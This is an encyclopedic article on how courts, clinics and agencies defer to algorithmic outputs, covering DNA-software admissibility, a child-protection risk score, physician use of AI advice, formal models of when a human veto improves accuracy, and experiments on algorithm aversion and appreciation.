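# Institutional deference to algorithmic expertise in courts, medicine and regulation

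## Deference, override and veto in courts, clinics and agencies

Courts, hospitals and public agencies increasingly rely on software for judgements that their own staff could not reproduce. A program may assess whether a suspect contributed to a mixture of several people's DNA, suggest a diagnosis, or estimate the risk that a child will come to harm. A judge, doctor or official usually makes the final decision. Institutional deference to algorithmic expertise occurs when that person, or the body they work for, treats the software's output as settled because of its source. Researchers in law, medicine, psychology and economics have studied when people defer, when they refuse to, and whether either improves decisions.

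In a federal gun case in Pennsylvania, the trial judge had to decide whether a jury could hear a DNA result calculated by a private company's program. State police had found a gun in a bag that also held Hunter Anderson's identification. Their laboratory detected DNA from several people on the gun but could not determine whether Anderson's was among it. The police then sent the data to the company, Cybergenetics, whose program TrueAllele produced a likelihood ratio of 11.5 trillion. By its calculation, the DNA mixture was that many times more probable if Anderson had contributed to it than if someone else had. The judge refused the defence's request for the program's source code, the human-readable text that implements its method, and ruled the evidence admissible after a two-day hearing. An appeals court agreed in March 2026, and Judge Bove (2026), in *United States of America v. Hunter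 Ryan Anderson*, called the method "reliable enough".

In an experiment reported in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 questions about skin conditions. After answering each question, they saw an AI system's answer with the guidelines, textbooks or case reports it cited, and could then keep or change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% before they saw the answers from the system, called CORA, to 82.6% after.

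In Allegheny County, also in Pennsylvania, staff on a child-protection hotline decide which calls to investigate. Since August 2016 most calls have come with a risk score from 1 to 20, based on two statistical models that use county records to estimate whether a child will be removed from home and whether another call about the child will follow. The worker sees the highest score for any child involved. If the removal score reaches 18, the worker needs a supervisor's approval to leave the call uninvestigated. For a time a software fault fed the models zeros in place of real data, so some scores were wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied what the workers did with the wrong scores.

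### Terms

An overseer is a person with formal power to accept or reject an algorithm's output, such as the judge, the physician or the hotline worker. An override is an overseer's decision that departs from the output, and it is a false override if the output was correct. A veto is the power to override, whether or not the overseer uses it.

Deference means adopting an output because of its source, without settling the question independently. It is narrower than agreement. In the CORA experiment, 498 of 736 answers were right both before and after the physician saw the advice. A tally of agreement would count most of them as cases of following the advice, although the physicians had already reached the right answer on their own. A change of mind is not always deference either, since a physician who reads the cited guideline and finds it convincing has settled the question on the evidence.

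Algorithm aversion is giving algorithmic advice less weight than equal or worse human advice. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named the pattern in *Algorithm Aversion*, which reports five studies. People who had seen a statistical model make forecasts, and therefore mistakes, became less willing to bet on it, even when they had also seen it beat a human. Algorithm appreciation is giving advice more weight because it is said to come from an algorithm. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found this among lay people who received identical advice under different labels. The findings are compatible. As Logg and colleagues point out, participants in the 2015 studies who had not seen the model perform chose it more often than they chose the human forecaster.

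Automation bias is accepting an automated output without the scrutiny that would have exposed its error. It can lead to errors of omission, as when a hotline worker drops a worrying call because the score is low, or errors of commission, as when a worker orders an investigation because of a mistaken high score, despite contrary evidence in the file. Algorithm appreciation can be sensible if the algorithm is the better adviser, but automation bias is by definition a fault, because an available check would have caught the error.

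### Having a veto and being able to use it

The European Union's AI Act requires more than a formal power of veto, which is easy to write into a procedure. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), which models the Act's oversight duty, interprets Article 14 as requiring a human who is able to override a high-risk system, not merely one who is present.

The ability to override a system depends partly on skill and partly on working conditions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists four conditions: overseers know they may override, their training includes cases where the system is known to be wrong, they have information about the output's confidence and limits when they decide, and they face no career penalty for slowing the work. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes the same conditions failing when the person stays in the process but has too little time, no access to the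 underlying data, or an employer who rewards speed over checking.

The Allegheny fault gives a rare measure of how well workers distinguished faulty scores from sound ones. They overrode the screen and did not investigate in 34% of all calls flagged for mandatory investigation, and in 43% of those flagged only because of bad data, so they recognized faulty flags to a modest degree. They did better when the fault made a score too low. Among calls showing a score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those the screen underrated and around 30% of the rest. In all these figures, an error is a departure from the score the model should have shown, which is itself only an estimate of danger to the child. But later events supported the workers. After visiting, investigators opened a case for more than half of the underrated calls and for 15% of the others in that band.

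De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute this mainly to access and experience. The workers could still open the county's records, which held the correct information, and they had learned the job before the score was introduced. The data could not show whether people hired afterwards would do as well.

A harder problem arises when the machine is better than its overseer. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) argues that the better a system performs, the less any human authority can meaningfully second-guess it, and that further technical improvement cannot solve this problem. However, an overseer who is less accurate overall can still improve decisions if the errors they catch outweigh the correct outputs they overturn.

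### Where an institution can defer

An institution makes several decisions about a system, and it can defer at any of them.

Deference begins with adoption. When a crime laboratory buys DNA software or a county commissions a risk model, somebody has to judge whether the product works. The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021) reported that government laboratories using TrueAllele did not get its source code. A laboratory can still run a validation study, which tests the software on samples whose true answer is known. If it relies on the vendor's assurances instead, it has deferred before using the software on any case.

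Admission is the decision to let an output count at all. In an American federal court, the judge asks whether the expert's method is reliable, which is a lower bar than whether the result is correct, and leaves remaining doubts to cross-examination. The appeals court in Anderson's case took this approach to the objection that the prosecution's expert had helped write seven of TrueAllele's eight peer-reviewed validation studies. Anderson had pleaded guilty after the admissibility ruling, so the expert was never cross-examined before a jury. Agencies make a similar decision when they choose what appears on a worker's screen. Allegheny County shows no score where it has too little information, which left 7.5% of calls without one. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, studied a county where the screen highlights the highest score among the children on a referral,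 beside a chart of how often children at each score enter foster care within two years.

Someone must then decide whether to follow the output in a particular case, and institutions often set a default. Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) explains that staff are expected, but not required, to investigate a referral with a top score. Staff followed this default in 61% of flagged referrals between December 2016 and November 2018 and departed from it in the other 39%.

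Later review can be as deferential as the original decision. The appeals court in Anderson's case examined the DNA ruling only for abuse of discretion, a standard that gives the trial judge considerable latitude. In Allegheny, a worker needs a supervisor's approval to drop a flagged call but not to pursue it. This may prevent careless overrides, but it also means that a mistaken flag gets less scrutiny when the worker accepts it than when the worker objects.

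### Why an institution's deference differs from a person's trust

Institutions are slower than individuals to stop using a tool they no longer trust, in part because their past decisions bind or persuade later decision-makers. The government's expert in Anderson's case testified that courts had admitted TrueAllele 37 times, and the appeals court counted this, together with the program's use by about 400 organisations, towards its general acceptance among specialists. Each admission can therefore help to support the next. Cybergenetics' *Appellate Decisions* (2026), the company's own tally, reports that judges have now admitted the program more than fifty times and that higher courts have upheld it in all nine appeals. The court in Anderson's case also had before it 42 validation studies and similar results from five unaffiliated programs, so the reasoning is not purely circular. Precedent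 also does not settle every case. NACDL's *United States v. Tyler Scott Johnston*, a case page from the American association of criminal defence lawyers, records a 2025 ruling that excluded DNA evidence because of gaps in the particular laboratory's capability, missing information from the government and a comforter that six relatives had used.

A procurement contract can also determine in advance who may inspect the code, who may test the system and who learns of a fault. An individual doctor or hotline worker works under those terms and has little chance to renegotiate them.

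Workload matters because management usually controls it, not the overseer. Parasuraman and Manzey's review of the experimental literature, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that people monitor automation less well when other tasks compete for their attention. This affected experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not prevent it. An agency that doubles its staff's caseload therefore weakens their veto even if the rules stay the same.

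The effect of liability is harder to measure. Someone who follows an approved system and is wrong can point to the policy, while someone who overrides it and is wrong has made a visible personal choice. Fear of blame could therefore encourage deference even in an overseer who distrusts the output, though a rule that punished uncritical acceptance would discourage it. For now, contracts may matter more than statute. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* predicts that until late 2027 contracts will determine, if anything does, whether the human fallback in European systems is real.

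### Two opposite failures

An overseer can err by following a wrong output or by rejecting a right one, and average accuracy does not show how often each happens. In the CORA experiment, the physician started out wrong and the system was right in 171 decisions. Physicians took the correct advice in 110 of them and rejected it in 61. In another 48 decisions, the physician started out right and the system was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 31 of these and gave it up in 17. They therefore judged well at almost the same rate in both situations, about 64% and 65%. They missed more correct answers by rejecting good advice than by following bad advice only because CORA was right more often than it was wrong.

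Getting physicians to accept more correct advice can also make them accept more wrong advice. When physicians thought that at least one cited source supported CORA's answer, they adopted 77% of its correct advice, compared with 34% when they saw no support. But they resisted only 35% of its wrong advice, compared with 92% when they saw no support. The figures for wrong advice rest on 48 decisions, and the physicians' own ratings defined the groups, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference. Better design can sometimes reduce both failures. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) compared a model working as an agent with tools to a version of the same model that did not. Physicians trusted 49 wrong outputs and distrusted 5 right ones from the agent, compared with 67 and 37 from the other version.

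### Kinds of evidence

No single kind of study covers all of this. In *Man and Machine*, a review of risk assessment in criminal courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) distinguish how well a tool predicts, whether it predicts better than a judge, and what happens when a judge receives its advice. They stress that answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Validation studies address only the tool. Laboratory experiments let researchers plant errors and count who catches them, but participants see tidier information than a working judge does and have less at stake. Trials with professionals test people with the right expertise, though often on invented cases, while field trials can show whether real decisions change. Court rulings and official inquiries show what an institution accepted and on what grounds, which may have little to do with whether the software was right. Records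 of deployed systems capture real decisions but usually cannot show what would have happened under the opposite decision. For example, nobody can observe whether a defendant whom a judge jailed would have offended if released. The Allegheny records are unusual because the fault put wrong scores in front of trained staff handling real allegations. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that no researcher could ethically have arranged this as a randomised trial.

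## When a less accurate overseer's veto improves decisions

In a yes/no decision, such as whether to investigate a report of child abuse, an overseer who rejects the software's answer chooses the opposite one. Suppose the software is right with probability a, and the overseer rejects a share h of its wrong answers and a share f of its right ones. Each rejected wrong answer becomes a correct decision and each rejected right answer becomes a mistake, so the veto changes accuracy by (1 − a)h − af.

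The veto therefore raises accuracy only if h/f is greater than a/(1 − a). The overseer must be more than 9 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one when the software is 90% accurate, 19 times at 95% and 99 times at 99%.

Suppose an overseer catches half of the software's errors (h = 0.5) and wrongly rejects one correct answer in twenty (f = 0.05). The table shows the average result over 1,000 decisions.

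| Software's accuracy | h/f needed | Errors caught | Correct answers overturned | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 50 | 45 | +0.5 points |
| 95% | 19 | 25 | 47.5 | −2.25 points |
| 99% | 99 | 5 | 49.5 | −4.45 points |

The overseer is equally skilled in every row. As the software improves, there are fewer errors to catch and more correct answers to spoil.

In other words, more than half of the overrides must be right. In the example, 53% are right when the software is 90% accurate and 34% when it is 95% accurate. An institution can apply this test only where it eventually learns the correct answer, as economists have managed to do for some bail decisions.

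If a less accurate overseer overrides the software at every disagreement, their decisions replace the software's and accuracy falls to their level. Such an overseer can improve decisions only by accepting the software's decision in most disagreements and vetoing it when there is particular reason to think it wrong. An overseer's average accuracy is a poor guide to whether they can do this.

The condition can be checked against counts from the CORA experiment with physicians, which imply that the system was right in 644 of 736 decisions (87.5%). Physicians still ended with a wrong answer in 67 of those 644 (about 10%), and with a right answer in 31 of the 92 where the system was wrong (about 34%). The ratio of these shares is roughly 3, below the 7 that the condition requires. The advice made the physicians much more accurate than they had been alone, but adopting every answer the system gave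 would have produced 36 more correct decisions.

### When one error costs more than the other

Accuracy gives all errors equal weight, but few institutions consider all errors equally serious. Let C be the harm that an error would have caused if the overseer had not corrected it, and c the harm from an error that the overseer introduces. The veto is worthwhile if h/f exceeds a/(1 − a) multiplied by c/C.

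Suppose a screening tool is right about 95% of the patients it clears, and a doctor can recall any of them. The doctor recalls half of the sick patients and 5% of the healthy ones. For every 1,000 patients cleared, the doctor recalls 25 who are sick and 47 or 48 who are healthy, so accuracy falls by 2.25 percentage points, as in the table. The veto is still worth having if missing a sick patient is more than 1.9 times as bad as recalling a healthy one, and for a serious disease it may be many times worse.

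The same imbalance in harms makes it harder for a doctor to improve decisions by dismissing the tool's alarms. If 95% of alarms are correct and a missed illness is 20 times as bad as a needless test, the doctor would have to be more than 380 times as likely to dismiss a false alarm as a true one for the dismissals to do more good than harm. A rule that makes it easy to escalate a case and hard to drop one can therefore make sense.

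A difference in how bad two kinds of error are is not enough reason to give a human the veto. If everyone agrees that missed illnesses are 20 times as bad as false alarms, the hospital can lower the tool's threshold for all patients. The doctor's veto has to improve decisions more than that simpler change does, which usually means that the doctor must have information that the tool lacks.

### Meehl's broken leg

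The psychologist Paul Meehl made the classic case for preferring formulas to expert judgement in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. The book reviewed about twenty studies comparing clinicians' predictions with statistical ones, and the statistical methods generally did as well or better. In a 1996 preface, quoted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl cited a later analysis of 136 studies from many fields, of which at most 5% favoured the clinician's informal judgement.

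An institution that decides thousands of cases will make the fewest errors overall by following the group rate, unless it knows something more about the individuals. This is true even if a group rate does not describe an individual, which is a long-standing objection to using one. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular delinquent from such a home has an 80% chance of doing so.

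Meehl allowed for cases where an observer has information that the formula lacks. Suppose a formula predicts with 90% probability that a man will go to the cinema tonight, and an observer knows that he broke his leg this morning. The observer should ignore the formula, because the broken leg will almost certainly stop him from going, and broken legs are too rare for the formula to include.

Such knowledge can justify a veto even if the overseer misses most of the software's errors. Suppose the software makes 1,000 decisions with 90% accuracy, and the overseer has decisive private information in ten of them. The overseer overrides those ten and is right in nine, for a net gain of eight correct decisions. The overseer in the table, who caught half of all errors, had a net gain of five.

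The gain disappears quickly if the overseer mistakes ordinary details for broken legs. Twenty further overrides based on uninformative details would be right only about twice, because the system is wrong in a tenth of cases. They would turn the gain of eight into a loss of about eight. During the software fault, the county's records gave Allegheny's hotline workers useful private information.

### Formal and real authority

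Even an overseer who could find useful information may have little reason to look for it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In its economic model, a principal such as a company board holds the right to decide, and an agent such as a manager proposes a project. Each can make an effort to learn what the possible projects would yield.

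A principal who learns this chooses the project they like best, while one who learns nothing approves the agent's proposal, because their interests at least partly overlap and a project picked blindly could be much worse. In the second case, the agent has real authority and the principal has only formal authority.

Better advice weakens the principal's incentive to check it. Let B be the principal's benefit from their preferred project, E the probability that the principal learns the facts, and e the probability that the agent does. Let α be the share of B that the principal can expect from the agent's preferred project. The principal's payoff is EB + (1 − E)eαB, minus the cost of investigating. Raising E is therefore worth (1 − eα)B per unit, before subtracting that cost. If the agent's proposals deliver 90% of the possible benefit on average, investigating can add only the remaining 10%,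 and if they deliver 99%, only 1%.

In this model, a sensible overseer of excellent software would thus check very little, without being lazy or trusting the software too much. An overseer who rarely checks is also badly placed to notice if the software later gets worse. Overload and urgency shift real authority further towards the agent. Aghion and Tirole give the example of outside examiners who first look at a thesis when it arrives for judgement and usually have to accept it.

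The comparison with software is imperfect in two ways. Human agents show more initiative when left alone, which is part of the benefit of not intervening, but risk-assessment software does not. The model also assumes that a principal who investigates successfully learns everything relevant. A judge could spend a week studying a DNA mixture and still know less about it than the software's developers, so checking may be even less useful than the model implies.

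### Recommendations as costly defaults

Fear of blame can also keep an overseer from using good information. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a decision-maker who suffers personally after departing from a recommendation and turning out to be wrong. Their main example is a judge who can jail a defendant, the safe option, or release them, the risky one. The judge and the algorithm each have some information that the other lacks.

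Suppose jailing someone needlessly does society 1 unit of harm, and a release that ends in a new crime or a missed court date does 4. Release does less expected harm when the chance of that bad outcome is below 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. Suppose also that the judge expects to suffer 5 extra units of personal harm if they release someone against the algorithm's recommendation and it goes badly. When the algorithm recommends jail, the judge's threshold then drops to 1/(1 + 4 + 5), or 10%. The judge will now jail defendants whose risk they put at between 10% and 20%, even though by the judge's own estimate release would be better for society.

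A judge is likely to face worse personal consequences for releasing a defendant who then commits a crime than for jailing one who would have stayed out of trouble, because only the first mistake is visible. McLaughlin and Spiess make the same point about doctors, who have more to fear from a missed diagnosis than from an unnecessary test.

In their model, pressure to comply makes decisions worse because it suppresses the judge's private information, and a recommendation can even lead to worse decisions than no recommendation. This result depends on the judge combining all the information correctly. If a judge too readily treats cases as exceptions, the same pressure might prevent more mistaken overrides than sound ones.

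McLaughlin and Spiess propose two changes to the algorithm. It could recommend the safe option less often, to offset the judge's reluctance to depart from it. It could also give no recommendation when its information is weak. They cite a sepsis-prediction system that can return "I don't know". If withholding advice carries no penalty, there is always a way to choose which cases get advice so that decisions are at least as good as those of the human alone or the algorithm alone. In experiments, teams of people and AI often do worse than that.

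Withholding the algorithm's output can help even when the overseer would otherwise see a full risk score. Hiding a borderline score loses some information, but such a score gives a judge little guidance and may still push them towards the choice that seems safe. The improvement is not guaranteed, and a judge who knows why scores are withheld may infer from a missing score that the case is borderline.

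### Should an expert's view replace one's own?

Philosophers have debated the more basic question of whether someone who recognises a better judge should give their own reasons any weight. Baril's *Epistemic Authority* reviews the 2012 book of that title, in which the philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues that they should not. Her preemption thesis holds that an authority's belief is a reason that replaces a person's other reasons on the question, rather than being added to them.

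Zagzebski starts from the claim that people have to trust themselves, because they cannot check their own perception and memory without relying on them. Other people have similar faculties, so consistency requires trusting them to some degree too. Some of them are also better placed to find the truth. A person should treat someone else as an authority if they conscientiously judge that adopting that person's beliefs will serve them better, on reflection, than working the matter out alone.

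Baril doubts that trusting oneself gives a reason to trust others. If people trust themselves to avoid inner conflict, that gives them no reason to trust a stranger with similar faculties. Even if it did, the argument would not extend to software, which does not share human faculties. Zagzebski nonetheless counts thermometers and GPS systems as authorities, and deference to instruments like these has to be justified by how well they perform.

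Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, sets out the argument from performance: if an authority reliably does better than you, mixing in your own judgement risks making the result worse. This applies to an overseer who overrides the software at every disagreement, but not to one who does so only on learning a decisive fact the software lacks, such as a broken leg. Whether overseers should replace their own reasons with the software's output or weigh the two together therefore depends partly on how well they can weigh them, and Meehl's evidence suggests that many professionals do this badly.

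Other philosophers reject preemption as a general rule. Jäger, in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), argues that replacing all of one's earlier reasons causes problems. Lackey, in *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* (2016), concludes that people should neither always add an authority's reasons to their own nor always replace their own with the authority's. Lange thinks the usual objections to preemption are stronger for AI. A doctor who defers to a human specialist can often reconstruct the specialist's reasoning, but one who defers to an opaque system may give up their own reasons and receive only a verdict. The system's success may also lead the doctor to assume that it already accounts for whatever the doctor knows.

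### How a novice can identify an expert

People have to identify an authority before they can defer to it, and *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) notes a tension between using evidence to pick an authority and then believing what it says because it is an authority. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. The novice can look at how well each expert answers the other's arguments, how many other experts agree with each, what credentials each holds, what interests might bias them, and how often they have been right before.

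Several of these tests are weaker than they look. A fluent speaker can seem better informed than someone who knows more. Agreement among experts adds weight only if they reached their views somewhat independently, since a thousand followers who repeat a guru's opinion add nothing to it. On bias, Goldman cites a study of published reports on cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of reports with non-profit funding and 5% of those funded by drug companies. These tests also apply to software. In Anderson's case, the objection to who wrote TrueAllele's validation studies concerned both interest and independence.

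Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise, because anyone may later be able to check claims that only an expert can assess today. Few people in 2001 could calculate whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether it happens. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must have some expertise, even if the novice never learns how they make them.

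For many institutional decisions, no later event reveals the right answer, such as whose DNA was on a gun. A validation study supplies an artificial track record, which is useful only to the extent that its samples resemble real cases. Goldman also admits that a juror cannot research the past performance of rival witnesses. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic about whether novices can reliably reach better justified judgements in disputes between experts.

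### Can software be an authority?

According to *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), Rico Hauswald argues that AI can be an authority in a functional sense, because people relate to it much as they relate to human experts: it has knowledge they lack, they cannot follow its reasoning, and they defer to it. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine disagree in *Experts or Authorities?* (2024). They deny that AI systems can have genuine expertise, and that high accuracy obliges people to rely on a system's predictions. They are willing to grant expertise and authority to a human and an AI system working together.

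The disagreement is partly about what expertise requires. A narrow program can be an expert if that only means being reliably better placed to find the truth, but even an accurate one may not qualify if expertise requires understanding or intellectual virtues. Someone who denies that software is an expert can still accept that ignoring it would produce more errors, just as people rely on thermometers without considering them experts.

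Lange accepts that some AI systems could be authorities but thinks few current ones would easily qualify. The overseer should defer to those that do unless the question falls outside the system's validated domain, there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable person or system disagrees, or the system plausibly did not take some evidence into account, as in Meehl's broken-leg example.

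An overseer can do this job without being more accurate than the software on average, but they need to know enough to recognise the exceptions. Opacity makes that harder, because an overseer who cannot tell what information a system used cannot easily tell what it missed. Even an overseer who recognises some exceptions will improve accuracy only if more than half of their overrides are right, and one who finds an exception in every tenth case could still fall short of that.

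### Reasons that do not depend on accuracy

Lange separates this case for human control from moral arguments about accountability, responsibility and autonomy. Those arguments could support a veto even if it made decisions somewhat less accurate.

One such argument is that somebody should have to answer for a decision that harms a person. A named official can resign, apologise or face discipline, which a program cannot do. The objection is that a veto may misplace the blame. An overseer whose authority is only formal answers for results they could not control, while the people who bought the software, tested it and set its threshold may escape notice. Holding those people responsible might serve accountability better.

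Legitimacy is a separate concern. The law gives judges, not software companies, the power to jail people. Their decisions also involve value judgements, such as how many needless jailings are acceptable to prevent one crime. Any formula that recommends whom to jail has an answer to that question built in, and a veto allows an authorised official to reject it. But a legislature could authorise the formula and set these trade-offs in public, which might be more democratic than leaving them to each judge. Individual vetoes can also mean that similar people are treated differently depending on who handles their case.

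People also have an interest in reasons they can understand and contest, especially when they could lose their liberty, income or children. An overseer with a veto might provide such reasons, but can reject an output without being able to explain it. An official who adopts a score they do not understand may write a plausible justification afterwards. A simple formula with published weights could give the person more to contest. The right to a reasoned decision may therefore support disclosure and appeal more strongly than it supports a veto in every case.

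If a veto lowers accuracy, defenders of these arguments have to accept the extra errors or find another way to secure the same benefits. With the overseer in the table and software that is 95% accurate, the veto adds 22 or 23 wrong decisions per 1,000. That may be tolerable if the mistakes are unnecessary home visits that officials can apologise for, but much less so if they are wrongful convictions.

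## Laboratory experiments on taking advice from algorithms

In a laboratory, researchers know the correct answer and control what people learn about where advice came from, so they can measure deference more directly than court or agency records allow. Many use a judge-advisor design. The participant, called the judge although no court is involved, makes an estimate, sees some advice and then gives a final estimate. The weight of advice is the share of the distance to the advice that the participant moved:

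weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone guesses from a photograph that a man weighs 143 pounds, and the advice is 163. If their final estimate is 152, they have moved 9 of the 20 pounds toward the advice, so they gave it a weight of 45%. Keeping the first guess would give the advice a weight of 0%, and adopting the advice fully would give it 100%.

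The advice is usually a number without reasons, so people who move towards it are mostly relying on its source. The measure excludes anyone whose first guess already matched the advice, which suits the study of deference because those people agreed with the advice without deferring to it.

Giving advice a high weight does not always improve accuracy. If the adviser is one randomly chosen person, people generally do best by averaging their own guess with the adviser's, which gives the advice a weight of 50%. In earlier experiments that Logg and colleagues cite, people moved only 30% to 35% of the way toward the advice.

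### The same advice under two labels

Logg and colleagues asked 202 people to estimate a man's weight from a photograph. Everyone received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was the average of 415 earlier guesses and one pound below the man's true weight. Some read that it was the average estimate of past participants, and others read that an algorithm had calculated it from past participants' estimates. Both descriptions were true, since averaging is a simple algorithm. The average weight of advice, meaning how far people moved from their first estimate toward the advice, was 30% under the human label and 45% under the algorithmic one.

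People also gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from other people when they forecast the chart positions of pop songs (37% against 21%) and when they predicted how much a stranger would like a potential date (38% against 26%). Logg and colleagues asked 119 academic researchers, recruited mainly through a society for the study of judgement, to predict the dating result. On average, the researchers expected human advice to get 14 percentage points more weight.

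People can prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's and still use it too little. In a further experiment with 671 participants, the human advice came from one person and the algorithm's advice drew on the estimates of 314 people. Participants should therefore have given the person's advice a weight of about 50% relative to their own estimates, and the algorithm's about 100%. They gave the person's advice 24% and the algorithm's 34%, so they favoured the algorithm but fell further short of the best weight for it.

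Logg and colleagues compared 301 online participants with 70 US national security professionals, many of whom made forecasts for their jobs. Both groups estimated a man's weight and forecast three events, including whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union before July 2017. The online participants relied more on advice labeled as coming from an algorithm than on advice labeled as coming from people, while the professionals heavily discounted both. The two groups' forecasts were about equally accurate with human advice, but the professionals' were less accurate with algorithmic advice.

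The professionals also discounted human advice heavily, so this was not algorithm aversion. The accuracy result rests on only three forecasts, and the advice on one was poor. It gave a 12% chance of sanctions over a cyber attack before the end of 2016, and they came on 29 December. Still, an institution cannot assume that its most experienced staff will make the best use of a good tool.

### After people see the model fail

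Participants in these experiments decided how far to trust the advice without first learning how accurate it was. In 2015, Dietvorst and colleagues ran experiments in which some participants did learn this first. In the first experiment, 361 participants in a university laboratory played an admissions officer and predicted how well business students had done from their application data. Some began with 15 practice cases, seeing the true result beside the model's forecast, their own or both. A control group had no practice. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their bonus on ten more cases.

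Participants would have earned an average of $1.78 by relying on the model and $1.38 by relying on themselves. Seeing the model's errors still reduced their confidence in it, which averaged 3.04 on a five-point scale in the control group and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's forecasts. People who had seen only their own, larger errors did not become significantly less confident in themselves.

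Across all five experiments, people who saw both sets of practice forecasts were among the least likely to bet on the model, even though 83% of them had seen it do better. The effect also appeared in a second task, ranking American states by number of airline passengers, where people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Seeing the model err also made people less likely to choose it over another participant's forecasts, so pride in one's own judgement cannot be the whole explanation.

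Unrealistic expectations may be part of the cause. In one airline experiment, people who had not yet seen any forecasts expected the model to rank 30 of 50 states exactly right, when it could manage only 6. If such expectations do contribute, an agency that describes a new tool as nearly infallible may make its staff more likely to abandon it after the first visible mistake. But people also overestimated themselves, expecting about 17 exact answers when they could manage 2, and their own errors did not discourage them in the same way.

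### A small amount of control

People become more willing to use an imperfect model if they can change its forecasts. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked participants to predict school students' percentile scores on a mathematics test. Participants knew the model was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. They chose between using only their own forecasts and using the model's, and the researchers varied how much those who chose the model could change its forecasts.

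| Experiment | Changes allowed | Chose the model |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, 288 people | None | 32% |
| | Up to 10 percentiles on each forecast | 76% |
| | Any change to 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% |
| Online, 816 people | None | 47% |
| | Up to 10 percentiles on each forecast | 71% |
| | Up to 5 percentiles | 71% |
| | Up to 2 percentiles | 68% |

The amount of control made little difference. People who could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles moved it by 5 on average, and those limited to 2 also used less than their full allowance. Groups that could adjust the forecasts were more accurate, because more of their members used the model.

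The right to overrule some forecasts completely is closer to a veto, and the evidence that it improves accuracy is weaker. An earlier draft of *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, in a copy dated 2020, includes an airline experiment with 1,040 people. When participants could overrule 10 of the model's 20 forecasts, 77% chose the model, compared with 47% when they could change nothing. Yet their forecasts were no more accurate on average, partly because some of those who chose the model made large changes to its forecasts. A hotline worker who must either investigate a call or drop it cannot make a small adjustment, so the more encouraging results on small adjustments may not apply.

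In a third experiment, people who could modify the model's forecasts were more satisfied with the forecasting process and more likely to believe that the model forecast better than they did. A veto that changes almost no decisions might therefore make overseers more deferential by making them comfortable with the system.

In the laboratory experiment, one group saw the model's forecast before making their own and could use it as they liked. Their forecasts differed from the model's by about 8 percentiles on average, compared with about 19 for people who did not see it first. Dietvorst and colleagues think the first group anchored on the model's number. Some redesigned workflows address this risk by asking for the human's judgement first.

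### When people prefer a human

Qin and colleagues' (2025) meta-analysis, *AI aversion or appreciation?*, pooled 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They proposed that people prefer AI to humans only when they think the AI is more capable at the task and see no need to tailor the decision to the individual. When both conditions held, people favoured AI by 0.27 standard deviations (d = 0.27). Otherwise, they favoured humans by 0.50. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

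MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) gives fraud detection as a task for which people tend to favour AI, and therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis as tasks for which they want somebody to recognise their particular circumstances. On this account, people should resist software that analyses a DNA mixture less than a score that helps decide whether to jail someone. The two conditions predict an average, and individual results vary widely. In one version of the analysis in the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, tasks that met both conditions had an average effect of 0.20, but the range expected to contain 80% of comparable new results ran from −0.26 to 0.66, so some of these tasks will still produce aversion.

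Resistance may also be fading. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) pooled 440 results from two decades of experiments on consumers, with 76,142 participants. It found a small average preference against AI (d = −0.21), which approached zero in the most recent years and was smaller in more realistic studies. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) also found a small and decreasing reluctance, using 287 results from more than 119,000 people. The newest articles on Qin and colleagues' list date from 2022, so their estimates may overstate aversion today.

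The syntheses disagree about robots. Qin and colleagues found that appreciation was stronger for physical robots than for algorithms without a body, while Zehnle and colleagues found that responses to robots were the most negative.

Some of the conflict in this literature arises because researchers compare different things. Jussupow, Benbasat and Heinzl (2024), in *An integrative perspective on algorithm aversion and appreciation in decision-making*, distinguish four kinds of decision, according to whether people are evaluating algorithms, human advisers, their own judgement or some combination. They also point out that "algorithm" can mean a method of calculation or a physical or digital object that contains one. Studies that differ in these ways may all report "aversion" while measuring different things.

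In an experiment by Logg and colleagues with 403 people, 88% chose to base their bonus on a model's estimate when the alternative was another participant's estimate, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own. Confidence in the model was about the same in both groups, so the gap probably reflects people's faith in their own judgment more than any dislike of algorithms. An overseer who can veto an algorithm is usually also weighing it against their own opinion.

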